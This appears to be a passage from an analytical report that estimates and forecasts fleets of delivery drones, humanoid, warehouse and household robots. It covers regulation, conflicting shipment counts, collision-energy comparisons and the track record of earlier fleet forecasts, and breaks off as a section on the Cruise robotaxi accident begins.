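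A delivery drone that makes 20 trips a day, each about ten minutes long, might fly 1,000 to 1,500 hours a year. The delivery company keeps it charged and online, and the company's software controls when it leaves. Zipline told DroneXL that none of its flights involves joystick piloting, though its staff monitor every one. In September, Zipline described an over-the-air update that changed how its drones fly and cut 48 seconds from the median mission without new hardware.

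| Group | Approximate number | Control level |
|---|---|---|
| Toys and the simplest small drones | hundreds of thousands in the US | none, or the first |
| Hobby and most commercial drones | 1.4–2 million in the US | second, when the owner connects them |
| Farm drones | 500,000–800,000 worldwide | third while working |
| Drones based in automatic docks | perhaps tens of thousands worldwide | fourth |
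| Delivery drones | 1,000–5,000 in the US | fourth |

Farm drones belong at the third level for the same reason as cars with supervised self-driving. Software flies them along a planned route while someone in the field watches and refills the tank. That person is harder to do without than the driver of a Tesla because the drones need a fresh battery about every ten minutes.

Police forces, mines and power companies keep some drones in weatherproof docks that charge them and open on command, so an operator in an office can send one out. There is no reliable count of these docked drones, but they do the same kind of work as many drones that now need a pilot on site, and could replace those drones if the law allowed it.

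### Rules on flight beyond the pilot's sight

American law is the main obstacle. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the current rules, Part 107, require a commercial pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in view unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. Almost every drone therefore needs at least one person nearby. A proposed rule, Part 108, would routinely allow flights beyond the pilot's sight, with software flying the drone and a person supervising.

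The FAA published its Part 108 proposal in August 2025 but has not yet published the final version, which a presidential order required by 1 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over right of way. The proposal would make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones, except near airports and over the most crowded areas. Many small planes lack the equipment to broadcast their position, so their pilots have reason to object.

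The FAA sent the final text of the Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July but did not make it public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before a second deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

Delivery companies already operate under airline-type certificates and get permission for each area after an environmental review, which used to be slow. According to DroneXL, the FAA describes the process as taking six to eight months per site, yet it cleared 34 Amazon sites in five months of 2026, including 22 in Texas on one day. In July the FAA completed a national review that later applications can rely on. The draft of that review covered up to 1,150 deliveries a day from each site, according to DRONELIFE (2025).

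Limits on existing sites have loosened just as fast. The original 2022 review of Zipline's site at Pea Ridge, Arkansas, covered only 20 flights a day (FAA, 2026). The limit rose to 100 in 2023 and 400 in March 2026. Part 108 will therefore probably matter less for the three big delivery companies than for other operators. It could move tens of thousands of inspection, survey and police drones from the second control level to the fourth, though their owners would first have to buy docks or new aircraft. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* quotes industry officials who call the rule a starting point for commercial scale, so the change is unlikely to come in a single year.

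### Forecasts to the 2030s

To meet Uber's target of a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, Zipline would have to double its current 4,400 a day nearly eight times in about 38 months, or once every five months. Its daily deliveries seem to have doubled in a little under eight months during 2026. If they kept doubling every eight months, Zipline would make about 120,000 deliveries a day at the end of 2029, with a fleet of around 7,000 drones, including spares.

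Agreements already signed imply a similar number. Walmart has 21 Zipline sites and has agreed to add 300. At 400 deliveries a day each, the 321 sites could handle about 128,000 a day. Zipline is also seeking FAA approval for up to 65,000 deliveries a day in each of Phoenix and Tucson, from as many as 65 charging stations per area (Walsh 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). Each station would handle 1,000 a day, two and a half times the present limit in Dallas. The two cities would then supply an eighth of Uber's target. But Tucson's metropolitan area has about a million people, so 65,000 deliveries a day would be one for every 15 or so residents. Zipline is presumably asking for a higher limit than it expects to reach.

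A reasonable range for all American delivery drones in 2030 is 10,000 to 70,000. The upper end exceeds the FAA's forecast of 55,509 heavy drones of every kind that year, which is possible because the forecast does not account for Part 108. The lower end is more likely unless customers order far more often than they do now.

There is no official forecast for 2035, but demand sets a rough upper limit on the number of delivery drones. Americans order about 10 million restaurant meals and grocery deliveries a day through apps. If drones carried half of them and each drone made 17 to 30 deliveries a day, the fleet would be about 170,000 to 300,000. Many orders are too heavy for drones. Zipline's drone carries 8 pounds and Wing's larger model carries 5, so a week's shopping will still come by van. Parcel delivery could raise the limit, and so could a similar shift to drones in China, where drivers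 are paid less but cities are denser and the supply of drones is much larger.

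## Humanoid, warehouse and household robots

Households own about 100 million robot vacuum cleaners, and Amazon has about a million warehouse robots. Makers had shipped about 70,000 humanoid robots by early December 2026, but that fleet was doubling roughly every six months. Humanoids also attract the most concern, because a machine with arms and hands could in principle do much of what a person does. So far, most of them are in laboratories, classrooms and shows. Robot vacuums and warehouse robots are more numerous, but they are too light, too slow or too confined to hurt many people.

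### Five counts of the same six months

Published counts of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The analyst firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG) produced the lowest count, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. The market-research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

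The two highest shipment counts come from Chinese industry bodies and cover only Chinese makers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites over 30,000 units from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites over 40,000 from the Committee of 100, which put China's share of the world total at 97%.

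| Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | | | |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | | | |

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and Unitree, based in Hangzhou, are the two largest makers. IDC counts fewer Unitree robots than the other two analyst firms do but more than twice as many from all other makers, so its higher total comes entirely from smaller companies. The Committee's figure of 40,000 implies even more robots from smaller companies. Subtracting Counterpoint's numbers for AgiBot and Unitree leaves over 23,000 from other Chinese makers, about twice IDC's count for all other makers worldwide.

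The Committee did not disclose how it counted (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Several differences in definition could have contributed.

A gap this large most likely arises because some counts include orders. Tarre (2026), in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, reports IDC's 2025 figures as nearly 18,000 robots shipped and over 35,000 ordered in total. Including orders could therefore roughly double a count.

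Shipment counts also depend on whether they include small models. CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) puts AgiBot's 2025 shipments at about 5,200, of which only 1,300 were full-size, which IDC defines as at least 1.5 metres tall (张, *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*). A count limited to full-size robots would omit three-quarters of AgiBot's shipments. All three analyst firms evidently include smaller robots, so size would explain the Chinese totals only if the industry bodies also counted educational kits or toys.

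The treatment of wheeled robots probably explains less of the difference between the counts. Galbot, which makes two-armed robots on wheeled bases, ranks third in both Counterpoint's list and SAG's, so both firms seem to count robots without legs as humanoids. IDC or the Chinese bodies may count more of them, including some that others would class as mobile platforms with an arm on top.

Whether a firm counts robots when they are built, shipped or sold makes a smaller difference. According to 廖, Unitree's listing prospectus reports that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. The largest figure is about 10% above the smallest.

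Unitree's filing also suggests that analysts sometimes undercount shipments. The consultancy Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, about a quarter below the company's own figure. Counterpoint estimated 16,000 installations worldwide that year, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) puts Unitree's share at 27%, or about 4,300. The most believable range for the first half of 2026 is 20,000 to 30,000 shipments. The 40,000 figure is best treated as an upper limit until it is explained.

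### The fleet at the end of 2026

Counterpoint's newest figures show over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If makers kept up that pace, they shipped another 11,000 or so between the start of October and early December. Adding earlier years gives the number of humanoids shipped so far:

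2,500 (2024) + 16,000 to 18,000 (2025) + 38,000 + 11,000 = about 68,000 to 70,000

The 2024 figure is an estimate by Bank of America, and the few robots shipped before then barely affect the total. A range of 60,000 to 80,000 allows for differences between analysts. If the Committee of 100 is right that analysts have missed nearly half of this year's robots, the total is about 110,000. These figures are cumulative shipments, but the installed base can't be much smaller, because nearly all the robots are less than two years old. Research robots break often, though, and nobody publishes how many still work.

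By this method the fleet grew about 3.5-fold in 11 months:

11 × ln 2 / ln 3.5 = 6.1 months

That is twice as fast as robotaxis, though from a base that included hardly any working machines.

AgiBot and Unitree's combined share of shipments fell from 74% in the first half to 55% in the third quarter, when AgiBot had 28.8% and Unitree 26.1%. The share of UBTECH, a Shenzhen company, rose from 4.4% to 19.8%. These shares imply that AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly fewer than its quarterly average in the first half. UBTECH shipped about 3,200, up from fewer than 500 a quarter in the first half, so it accounted for over half of the industry's growth. Its new robots are built to interact with visitors.

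AgiBot probably has the largest humanoid fleet that a single maker could reach through its software. It had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree has shipped nearly 17,000 since the start of 2025. Both totals include robots that buyers keep offline or run on their own software, which is common in research.

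Most humanoid robots are made in China and stay there. Chinese companies made 95–97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought 78% of the total by IDC's count or over 85% by SAG's. If about a fifth of all humanoids have gone abroad, around 14,000 are outside China. In the United States, new foreign-made advanced robots now generally can't get the radio approval they need for import or sale, according to TechRepublic, though models approved earlier are unaffected.

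### Shipped robots and working robots

The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the more than 20,000 humanoids built in 2025, or some 2,000 robots, went into real-world use (Wang, *Humanoid robot production surges*, 2026). The rest went mainly to research, entertainment and data collection, in which people guide robots through tasks such as sorting objects to record training data for better software. Most real-world projects were small trials, funded largely by government subsidies, strategic investors or companies in the robot makers' own supply chains.

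Universities and research institutions bought 70–74% of Unitree's humanoids in 2025, and only about 9% went to industrial uses, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

IDC found that the share of robots going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres fell from 83.8% in the first half of 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research gives a fuller breakdown.

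| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data collection | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

SAG seems to contradict both firms, because it assigns over 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Most of the conflict may come from the word "commercial". Companies that rent out dancing robots for weddings and shop openings are commercial customers, and Counterpoint reports that they widely use AgiBot's small X2. If SAG counts these robots as commercial, its figure is a poor measure of how many robots do useful work.

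Applying Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing and logistics to all 38,000 shipments in the first nine months gives nearly 7,000 robots. Adding 2025's real-world deployments brings the total to almost 9,000. The number doing regular work is probably lower, since Counterpoint still describes most industrial and warehouse use as experimental. A reasonable estimate is 5,000 to 10,000 humanoids in factories and warehouses, mostly on trial, and perhaps a few thousand doing regular paid work in shops and theme parks. Shops and parks drove most of the third quarter's growth, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The Chimelong theme parks in southern China could have nearly 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026, and Galbot's robots now work routinely in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan.

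A robot's control level depends more on its job than on its model. A university's humanoid, like a hobby drone, is switched off much of the time. A show robot that performs with a handler nearby is at the third level, and a pharmacy robot that works alone overnight is at the fourth. Wang expects most robots to remain semi-autonomous in the near term, with people steering some tasks remotely. Remote steering helps a less capable robot do useful work, but it requires the robot to accept detailed commands from a distance.

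### What humanoids have done in factories

The best-documented factory deployment took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a robot from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for eleven months, ending in November 2025. Figure reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 operating hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW hasn't disputed these numbers.

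That is 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Figure also described daily ten-hour shifts, but 1,250 hours would fill only 125 of those, and eleven months contain about 230 working days. Either the robot worked on about half the days, or it was idle for much of each shift. Its total hours equal roughly eight months' work for one full-time employee. The deployment showed that a humanoid can repeat one task for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence that a humanoid could do several different jobs or work without staff nearby.

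Digit, a robot made by Agility Robotics, has worked longer in total, logging over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Interesting Engineering estimates that 40 to 150 Digits are in service or on trial, with a best estimate of 75. If 75 robots did all the work, they averaged about 870 hours each, or five months of 40-hour weeks.

Chinese makers have placed more robots in factories but published less about their performance. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, or roughly 760,000 yuan ($110,000) each. Its Walker S robots have sorted, carried, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on lines at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson. Operating hours and failure rates from these sites would be a better guide to performance than shipment counts.

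### Production targets and output so far

Chinese robot makers are roughly on track to meet their targets, while American robot makers have built a tiny fraction of what their factories are supposed to produce.

| Maker | Target or planned capacity | Built or shipped |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | revenue of over 10 billion yuan by 2027 | 20,000 built by September 2026 |
| Unitree | 10,000–20,000 shipped in 2026 | about 11,000 shipped by September |
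| UBTECH | 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026 | about 4,100 of all models shipped by September |
| Figure | 12,000 a year, then 100,000 | over 350 of one model built by April 2026 |
| Agility | 10,000 a year | 40–150 in service or on trial |
| 1X | about 10,000 a year | no verified deliveries by July 2026 |
| Tesla | 1 million a year | none from its new production line by July 2026 |

AgiBot would need to ship about 48,000 robots in a year to reach its target of 10 billion yuan, if it earns as much per robot as it did in the first half of 2026. In that period it earned nearly 2 billion yuan and shipped 9,700 humanoids, or about 206,000 yuan per robot. It would need to ship more if prices keep falling, and fewer if it earns more from software and rentals.

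The planned capacities for Figure and Agility come from the website Live in the Future, which reports a four-year timeline for Figure to reach 100,000 robots a year. These are aspirations that depend on a finished factory and enough customers, so forecasts should not treat them as expected output. 1X, a Norwegian-American home-robot maker, is a partial exception because it has over 10,000 pre-orders, although a pre-order normally costs the customer little and can be cancelled.

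Tesla has the widest gap between target and output. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Optimus humanoids would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. At the time of its July 2026 earnings call, Tesla was still installing its first Optimus production lines in Fremont, California. Musk called Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made, partly because its parts had no existing supply chain. By one press estimate, Tesla had built a few hundred earlier versions. A December headline in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives 2027 as the year Tesla will ship Optimus.

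Tesla is very unlikely to produce a million robots in 2027 from a line that hasn't started in 2026. The plan still deserves some credence, because the company knows how to build complicated machines in large numbers, and the shortage of suppliers is less severe in China, where a humanoid maker can find motors, gears and batteries within a few hundred kilometres.

### Forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2050

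Most forecasters expect growth to slow from its 2026 pace but still expect shipments to multiply many times. They disagree about how soon robots will be reliable enough for ordinary employers and whether households will buy them. Interesting Engineering collects several of the bank forecasts below.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | 500,000 shipped in 2030 | factories and warehouses buy most; homes buy few |
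| IDC | over 750,000 shipped in 2030 | technology matures and uses broaden |
| Bank of America | about 1 million shipped in 2030; 3 billion in use by 2060 | the cost of parts roughly halves; homes eventually take most |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.4 million shipped in 2035 | AI improves quickly and materials stay cheap |
| Interact Analysis | over 700,000 shipped for real work in 2035 | reliable, independent work comes only after 2032 |
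| Omdia | 2.6 million shipped in 2035 | growth of about 70% a year for a decade |
| Morgan Stanley | 13 million in use in 2035; 1 billion in 2050 | prices fall steadily; about 90% do commercial or industrial work |
| Citigroup | about 650 million in use in 2050 | a factory robot can repay its cost in as little as 36 weeks |

Forecasters have been raising their shipment forecasts during 2026. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* projected just over 510,000 shipments in 2030. Morgan Stanley now expects 50,000 shipments in China alone in 2026, up from the 14,000 it forecast in January, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

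The 2030 forecasts look reachable. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the industry will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. Getting from there to 500,000 in 2030 requires growth of 74% a year, and getting to 750,000 requires 93%. Shipments more than tripled in 2026. Adding up the shipments along each path gives the fleet at the end of 2030:

- at 74% growth: about 1.1 million
- at 93% growth: about 1.5 million

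Some of those robots will have worn out by then, so about a million in use is a sensible central estimate. A range of half a million to 2 million is safer, because much of today's demand comes from universities, data centres and theme parks, which won't keep tripling their orders. Further growth has to come from employers who expect a robot to pay for itself, and few of them have seen one do so yet.

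Forecasts for 2035 range more widely. If annual shipments grew evenly to the 1.4 million Goldman Sachs forecasts for that year, makers would have shipped about 4.5 million humanoids in total by then. The same calculation for Omdia's forecast of 2.6 million gives about 7.3 million. Omdia's forecast implies that shipments double about every 16 months from 13,000 in 2025, which is slower than the near doubling every year that Koetsier describes in *Top 10 Humanoid Robot Companies By Shipments Revealed*. To reach Morgan Stanley's forecast of 13 million, the fleet would have to grow by 54% a year from 1.5 million in 2030.

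Wang of Interact Analysis makes the most useful case for caution. He argues that today's humanoids can't yet work independently, switch between tasks and earn a return on investment all at once, and he cites short battery life and the lack of safety standards for working among people. But his forecast of 700,000 shipments excludes research and entertainment, so the total market in 2035 could be much larger. A fleet range of 4 to 13 million in 2035 covers most of these views. The lower half is more likely if reliable software arrives only after 2032.

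Prices have already fallen faster than some forecasters assumed. Morgan Stanley expected a humanoid to cost about $200,000 today and $50,000 in 2050. IDC put the average price at just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from around $37,000 a year earlier. That average includes many small robots, and UBTECH's full-size machines cost nearly four times as much, but Morgan Stanley's starting price is too high for China. Goldman Sachs's forecast of a $38 billion market for 1.4 million robots implies about $27,000 each, close to the present average.

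The forecasts for 2050 depend on much larger changes. The fleet would have to grow 34% a year to go from 13 million robots in 2035 to a billion in 2050. At a steady rate, it would gain about 250 million robots in the final year, nearly three times the number of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. This is not impossible for machines that weigh less than a tenth as much as a car. But nobody can infer it from sales of research and show robots, and it would require either a new industry that makes more units than today's car industry or a very different way of building factories.

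### Amazon's million and other mobile robots

Warehouses have far more robots than the humanoid industry has built. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed one million robots across its network of more than 300 sites. Most are low, wheeled robots that slide under shelves or carts and carry them to workers. The total also includes some fixed arms, and it may include retired robots, since "deployed" can mean every robot ever put into service.

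Amazon reported about 750,000 robots in the autumn of 2023, a little under two years earlier. At that rate, its fleet doubles in slightly over four years, much more slowly than the number of humanoids. If the rate holds, Amazon will have between 2 and 2.5 million robots at the end of 2030. Its robots are unusually easy to command together because the company's own software plans their routes. They belong at the fourth control level, although this control works only inside a warehouse.

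The IFR counted nearly 200,000 professional service robots sold in 2024. About 103,000 of them moved goods, about 42,000 worked in hospitality, often carrying dishes in restaurants, and over 25,000 cleaned floors. Amazon alone was adding about 140,000 robots a year, more than the IFR's total for moving goods, so the IFR evidently leaves out many robots that Amazon builds for itself. The world plausibly has 1.5 to 3 million mobile robots in warehouses and factories.

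IDC found that specialised wheeled robots still dominated warehouse work in 2025, even as humanoids spread to other uses. A flat platform on wheels is cheaper and steadier than a humanoid, and better suited to carrying a shelf.

Pavement delivery robots are much rarer. Starship had about 2,700 in late 2025, Serve Robotics reached 2,000 at the end of that year, and Coco had about 1,000. All three plan to expand greatly. Starship aims for 12,000 robots in 2027, and Coco has spoken of 10,000. Including other operators, there were probably 10,000 to 20,000 worldwide in late 2026. These robots operate among the public with nobody beside them, so a much larger share of them is at the fourth control level than of humanoids.

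Four-legged robots probably number between 50,000 and 150,000. Unitree had sold over 30,000 by autumn 2025, mostly small models for research, education and hobbyists. Boston Dynamics has sold around 2,000 of its larger Spot robots, which inspect factories and power plants. Humanoids provided over 51% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, so its four-legged fleet may grow more slowly.

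Robot vacuum cleaners outnumber humanoid, warehouse and other household robots combined. The IFR counted about 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most of them for cleaning floors. If each lasts four to six years, 80 to 120 million are in use. Many connect to their makers' servers through home Wi-Fi. In 2024 hackers took over several Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in American homes, drove them around and shouted insults through their speakers. The attacks invaded the owners' privacy and disturbed their sleep, but nobody was injured. Robot lawnmowers can do more damage because they have blades, but there are only a few million of them and they operate only in gardens.

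### Mass, speed and place of work

The energy a moving machine carries is a crude measure of how badly it can hurt someone by hitting them:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Speed matters most because it is squared. The table uses typical round figures for each machine. The humanoid's mass is within the 65–80 kg range that Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) gives for full-size models; small ones weigh about half as much.

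| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy | Where it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 kg | 50 km/h | 190,000 joules | public roads |
| Warehouse robot with a full load | 700 kg | 5.4 km/h | 790 joules | closed areas of warehouses |
| Full-size humanoid | 70 kg | 5.4 km/h | 80 joules | laboratories, shows, factories, shops |
| Pavement delivery robot | 50 kg | 6 km/h | 70 joules | pavements and campuses |
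| Small four-legged robot | 15 kg | 11 km/h | 70 joules | laboratories, homes, work sites |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4 kg | 1 km/h | 0.2 joules | homes |

One car at city speed has as much kinetic energy as about 245 fully loaded warehouse robots. A million of those robots, all moving at once, would have as much as about 4,100 cars, roughly the number in Waymo's fleet. This comparison overstates the danger from the robots, because most are waiting, charging or travelling empty at any given moment.

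Where these robots operate further limits the harm they could do. Most of Amazon's robots work in fenced areas where people don't normally walk, and their small wheels need a smooth, mapped floor, so they can't climb stairs or cross a car park. The people within reach are warehouse workers, and Amazon has only about 1.5 million employees of all kinds worldwide. Even if robots injured every one of them, which is impossible, the total would be less than 1% of the US population (about 3.4 million people) and so fall short of population-scale harm in that country, and doubling the number of robots wouldn't change that.

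Walking collision energy understates the harm a humanoid could do. A 70 kg robot that topples over can release about 600 joules, several times as much as in a walking collision. Its hands also matter more than its speed, since a robot that can open doors and use tools could cause harm that a delivery robot of the same weight could not. But using its hands this way requires software that can carry out a task in an unfamiliar place, and enough battery to finish it. A robot that loads one kind of metal part at a fixed station hasn't shown that ability. For now, the number of humanoids that could act effectively on their own among the public is probably far below the few thousand that do paid work.

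## How earlier fleet forecasts turned out

Some past forecasts of vehicle and drone fleets were too high, and others were too low. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year, but Tesla had fewer than 2,000 in late 2026. In November 2013 the FAA expected 7,500 small drones in American airspace within five years, but owners registered 37 times as many for commercial use alone. Forecasts for 2035 come from the same kinds of source, so the accuracy of these earlier forecasts affects how much weight the new ones deserve.

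| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | November 2013 | 7,500 small drones by 2018 | 277,000 commercial and about 1.2 million hobby drones |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | December 2013 | drone delivery in four or five years | regular American service from late 2022 |
| Frost & Sullivan | about 2014 | 180,000 self-driving cars shipped by 2020 | a few hundred driverless cars |
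| BI Intelligence | by 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 | probably right for driver assistance; a few hundred driverless cars |
| FAA | March 2016 | 2.7 million commercial drones sold in 2020 | about 94,000 registered that year |
| IHS Automotive | June 2016 | several thousand self-driving cars by 2020; nearly 21 million by 2035 | a few hundred driverless cars in 2020; 2035 still open |
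| FAA | March 2017 | 442,000 commercial drones in 2021 | 488,000 by the end of 2020 |
| FAA | March 2017 | over 3.5 million hobby drones in 2021 | 1.44 million at the end of 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | none |
| FAA | April 2019 | 835,000 commercial drones in 2023 | 842,000 registered, about 361,000 of them active |

### Self-driving cars by 2020

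The forecast of 10 million came from BI Intelligence, the research arm of Business Insider. It counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction", according to AVC's *Fun Friday* (2016), a blog post whose author said his own Tesla already qualified. Futurism also explained that the forecast covered only cars with a person in charge. Others soon repeated the number without the definition, as the World Economic Forum did in *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017). Cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring probably passed 10 million by 2020. As a forecast of driverless cars, 10 million was too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

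Other firms were more cautious. Frost & Sullivan expected about 180,000 self-driving cars, according to Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years*. IHS expected only several thousand by 2020, which was close to the actual number if test cars with safety drivers count.

The IHS forecast for 2035 cannot be checked yet. SiliconANGLE's *21 million self-driving vehicles to hit the road by 2035, IHS says* (2016) puts 4.5 million of those vehicles in the United States, 50% more than the 3 million Goldman Sachs now expects there. Today's 14,000 robotaxis would have to double every ten months to reach 21 million by the end of 2035, though private cars could make up much of that total.

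Musk's forecast sounded the most certain. He told investors that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road", according to Maxim's *Elon Musk Predicts 1 Million Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ By 2020*. Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019) reported a slightly different claim, that a million Teslas would be capable of driving themselves by mid-2020 and that owners could add them to a shared taxi network. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so it had roughly enough cars, but it lacked the software, and many of the cars lacked a powerful enough computer.

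Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. If the world's robotaxi fleet keeps doubling every year, it will reach a million vehicles in early 2033.

Even the forecast from Waymo, the most successful operator, was years too early. In March 2018 Waymo announced that it would take up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, starting around 2020. It now hopes to have 20,000 cars of all kinds by the end of 2027.

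### Amazon's delivery drones

According to CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), Bezos showed a prototype delivery drone on American television and said the service couldn't start before 2015, the earliest date for the necessary FAA rules. He guessed that it might take "four, five years", which meant 2017 or 2018.

How far off his estimate was depends on what counts as drone delivery. Amazon made a trial delivery to a customer in England in December 2016, earlier than he had estimated. But it had not introduced the service by September 2020, according to *Amazon.com and UPS Envision Eventually Delivering Packages Via Drones*. Regular American deliveries began only in late 2022, at least four years late. *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise* (Bishop, 2026) treats this year's planned expansion to nearly 500 cities and towns as fulfilling the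 promise, which would make it eight years late.

### The FAA's drone counts

The FAA's early drone forecasts were far too low. In a speech about the agency's first plan for drones, Michael Huerta, then its head, predicted 7,500, provided the necessary rules were in place (Huerta, in *UAS Roadmap*). A few years earlier, the agency had expected 25,000 small drones by 2020 (Garvey, Salerno and McMillin, *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*). Neither forecast accounted for cheap camera drones sold in shops.

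The FAA then overcorrected with a forecast that was too high. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency expected Americans to buy 7 million drones in 2020, 2.7 million of them for business. But the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reports that businesses registered only about 94,000 drones that year, about one twenty-ninth of the forecast business sales. Some buyers surely never registered their drones, but not enough to explain the gap.

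The 2017 forecast was more accurate for commercial drones than for hobby drones. ENR, a construction magazine, reported the forecast range for 2021 as 238,000 to 1.6 million commercial drones, and the actual number fell within that wide range. The forecast for hobby drones was more than double the actual number.

Forecasts could be wrong even for the current year. In 2018 the FAA expected 158,900 commercial drones by that December, but owners had registered about 277,000 by then. The agency described the shortfall as almost 80%, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA predicts commercial UAS fleet will triple over next five years* (2019), though by its own figures the total was about 75% above the forecast.

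In 2019 the FAA predicted that there would be 835,211 commercial drones in 2023. The FAA's *Emerging Aviation Entrants* reports 842,460 registrations, less than 1% more. But only about 361,000 of those drones were still active, so the forecast was more than double the number in use. The close match with registrations may have been partly luck, because the agency's 2021 forecast for 2023, made with two more years of data, was less accurate at 729,000.

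### How forecasters get their numbers

Most long-range forecasts of working machines multiply three numbers:

fleet = trips or jobs to be done × share that machines win × machines needed per trip or job

A version of this calculation is visible in Goldman Sachs's forecast for China. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the bank expects robotaxis to make up 0.3% of the shared-mobility fleet (taxis and ride-hailing cars) in 2026 and 36% in 2035. Dividing the number of robotaxis by their share gives the total fleet that the bank assumes:

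2026: 14,000 / 0.003 = about 4.7 million

2035: 3.1 million / 0.36 = about 8.6 million

In the forecast, the total fleet less than doubles while the robotaxi share rises 120-fold, so almost all the growth depends on the share, which has the least evidence behind it. Forecasters can count today's taxi rides, but they have to guess how many passengers will switch to robotaxis and how soon cities will allow it.

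In his interview, Bezos thought that drones could carry 86% of the items Amazon delivered, because those items weighed no more than five pounds. The actual share is far smaller. Amazon delivers roughly six billion parcels a year in the United States, so even if it meets its target of a million drone deliveries in 2026, drones would carry about 0.02% of them.

Forecasts can also be wrong about how many trips each machine makes. The FAA sizes its future fleet of air taxis by assuming that each aircraft makes 28 trips a day, two an hour for 14 hours. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth* (2026) calls this a very aggressive assumption. As with delivery drones, fewer trips per machine would mean a larger fleet, so optimism about trips per machine can partly offset optimism about the share.

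Regulation affects the share most directly. Bezos expected the FAA's rules no earlier than 2015, but the general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was still not final in early December 2026. Small drones that stay within sight faced much lighter rules, and their numbers far exceeded the early forecasts.

Falling prices also helped the small drone fleet grow. The FAA put the average price of a consumer-grade drone in commercial use at about $2,500 in 2019 and $1,500 in its 2024 edition. Forecasts that assume today's price will usually underestimate the fleet if manufacturing gets cheaper, and forecasts that assume a promised price cut will overestimate it if the cut never comes.

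Demand can fall even when machines are legal and cheap. The number of new hobby owners registering fell from 6,053 a month in 2023 to 4,782 a month in 2025. Presumably, most people who wanted a camera drone had already bought one, and many had lost interest. The 2017 forecast of 3.5 million hobby drones assumed that the early enthusiasm would last.

### The accident that ended Cruise's service

Accidents are the hardest of these problems to account for in a forecast. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), was one of Waymo's main rivals in 2023. That August, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. GM had predicted that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030.

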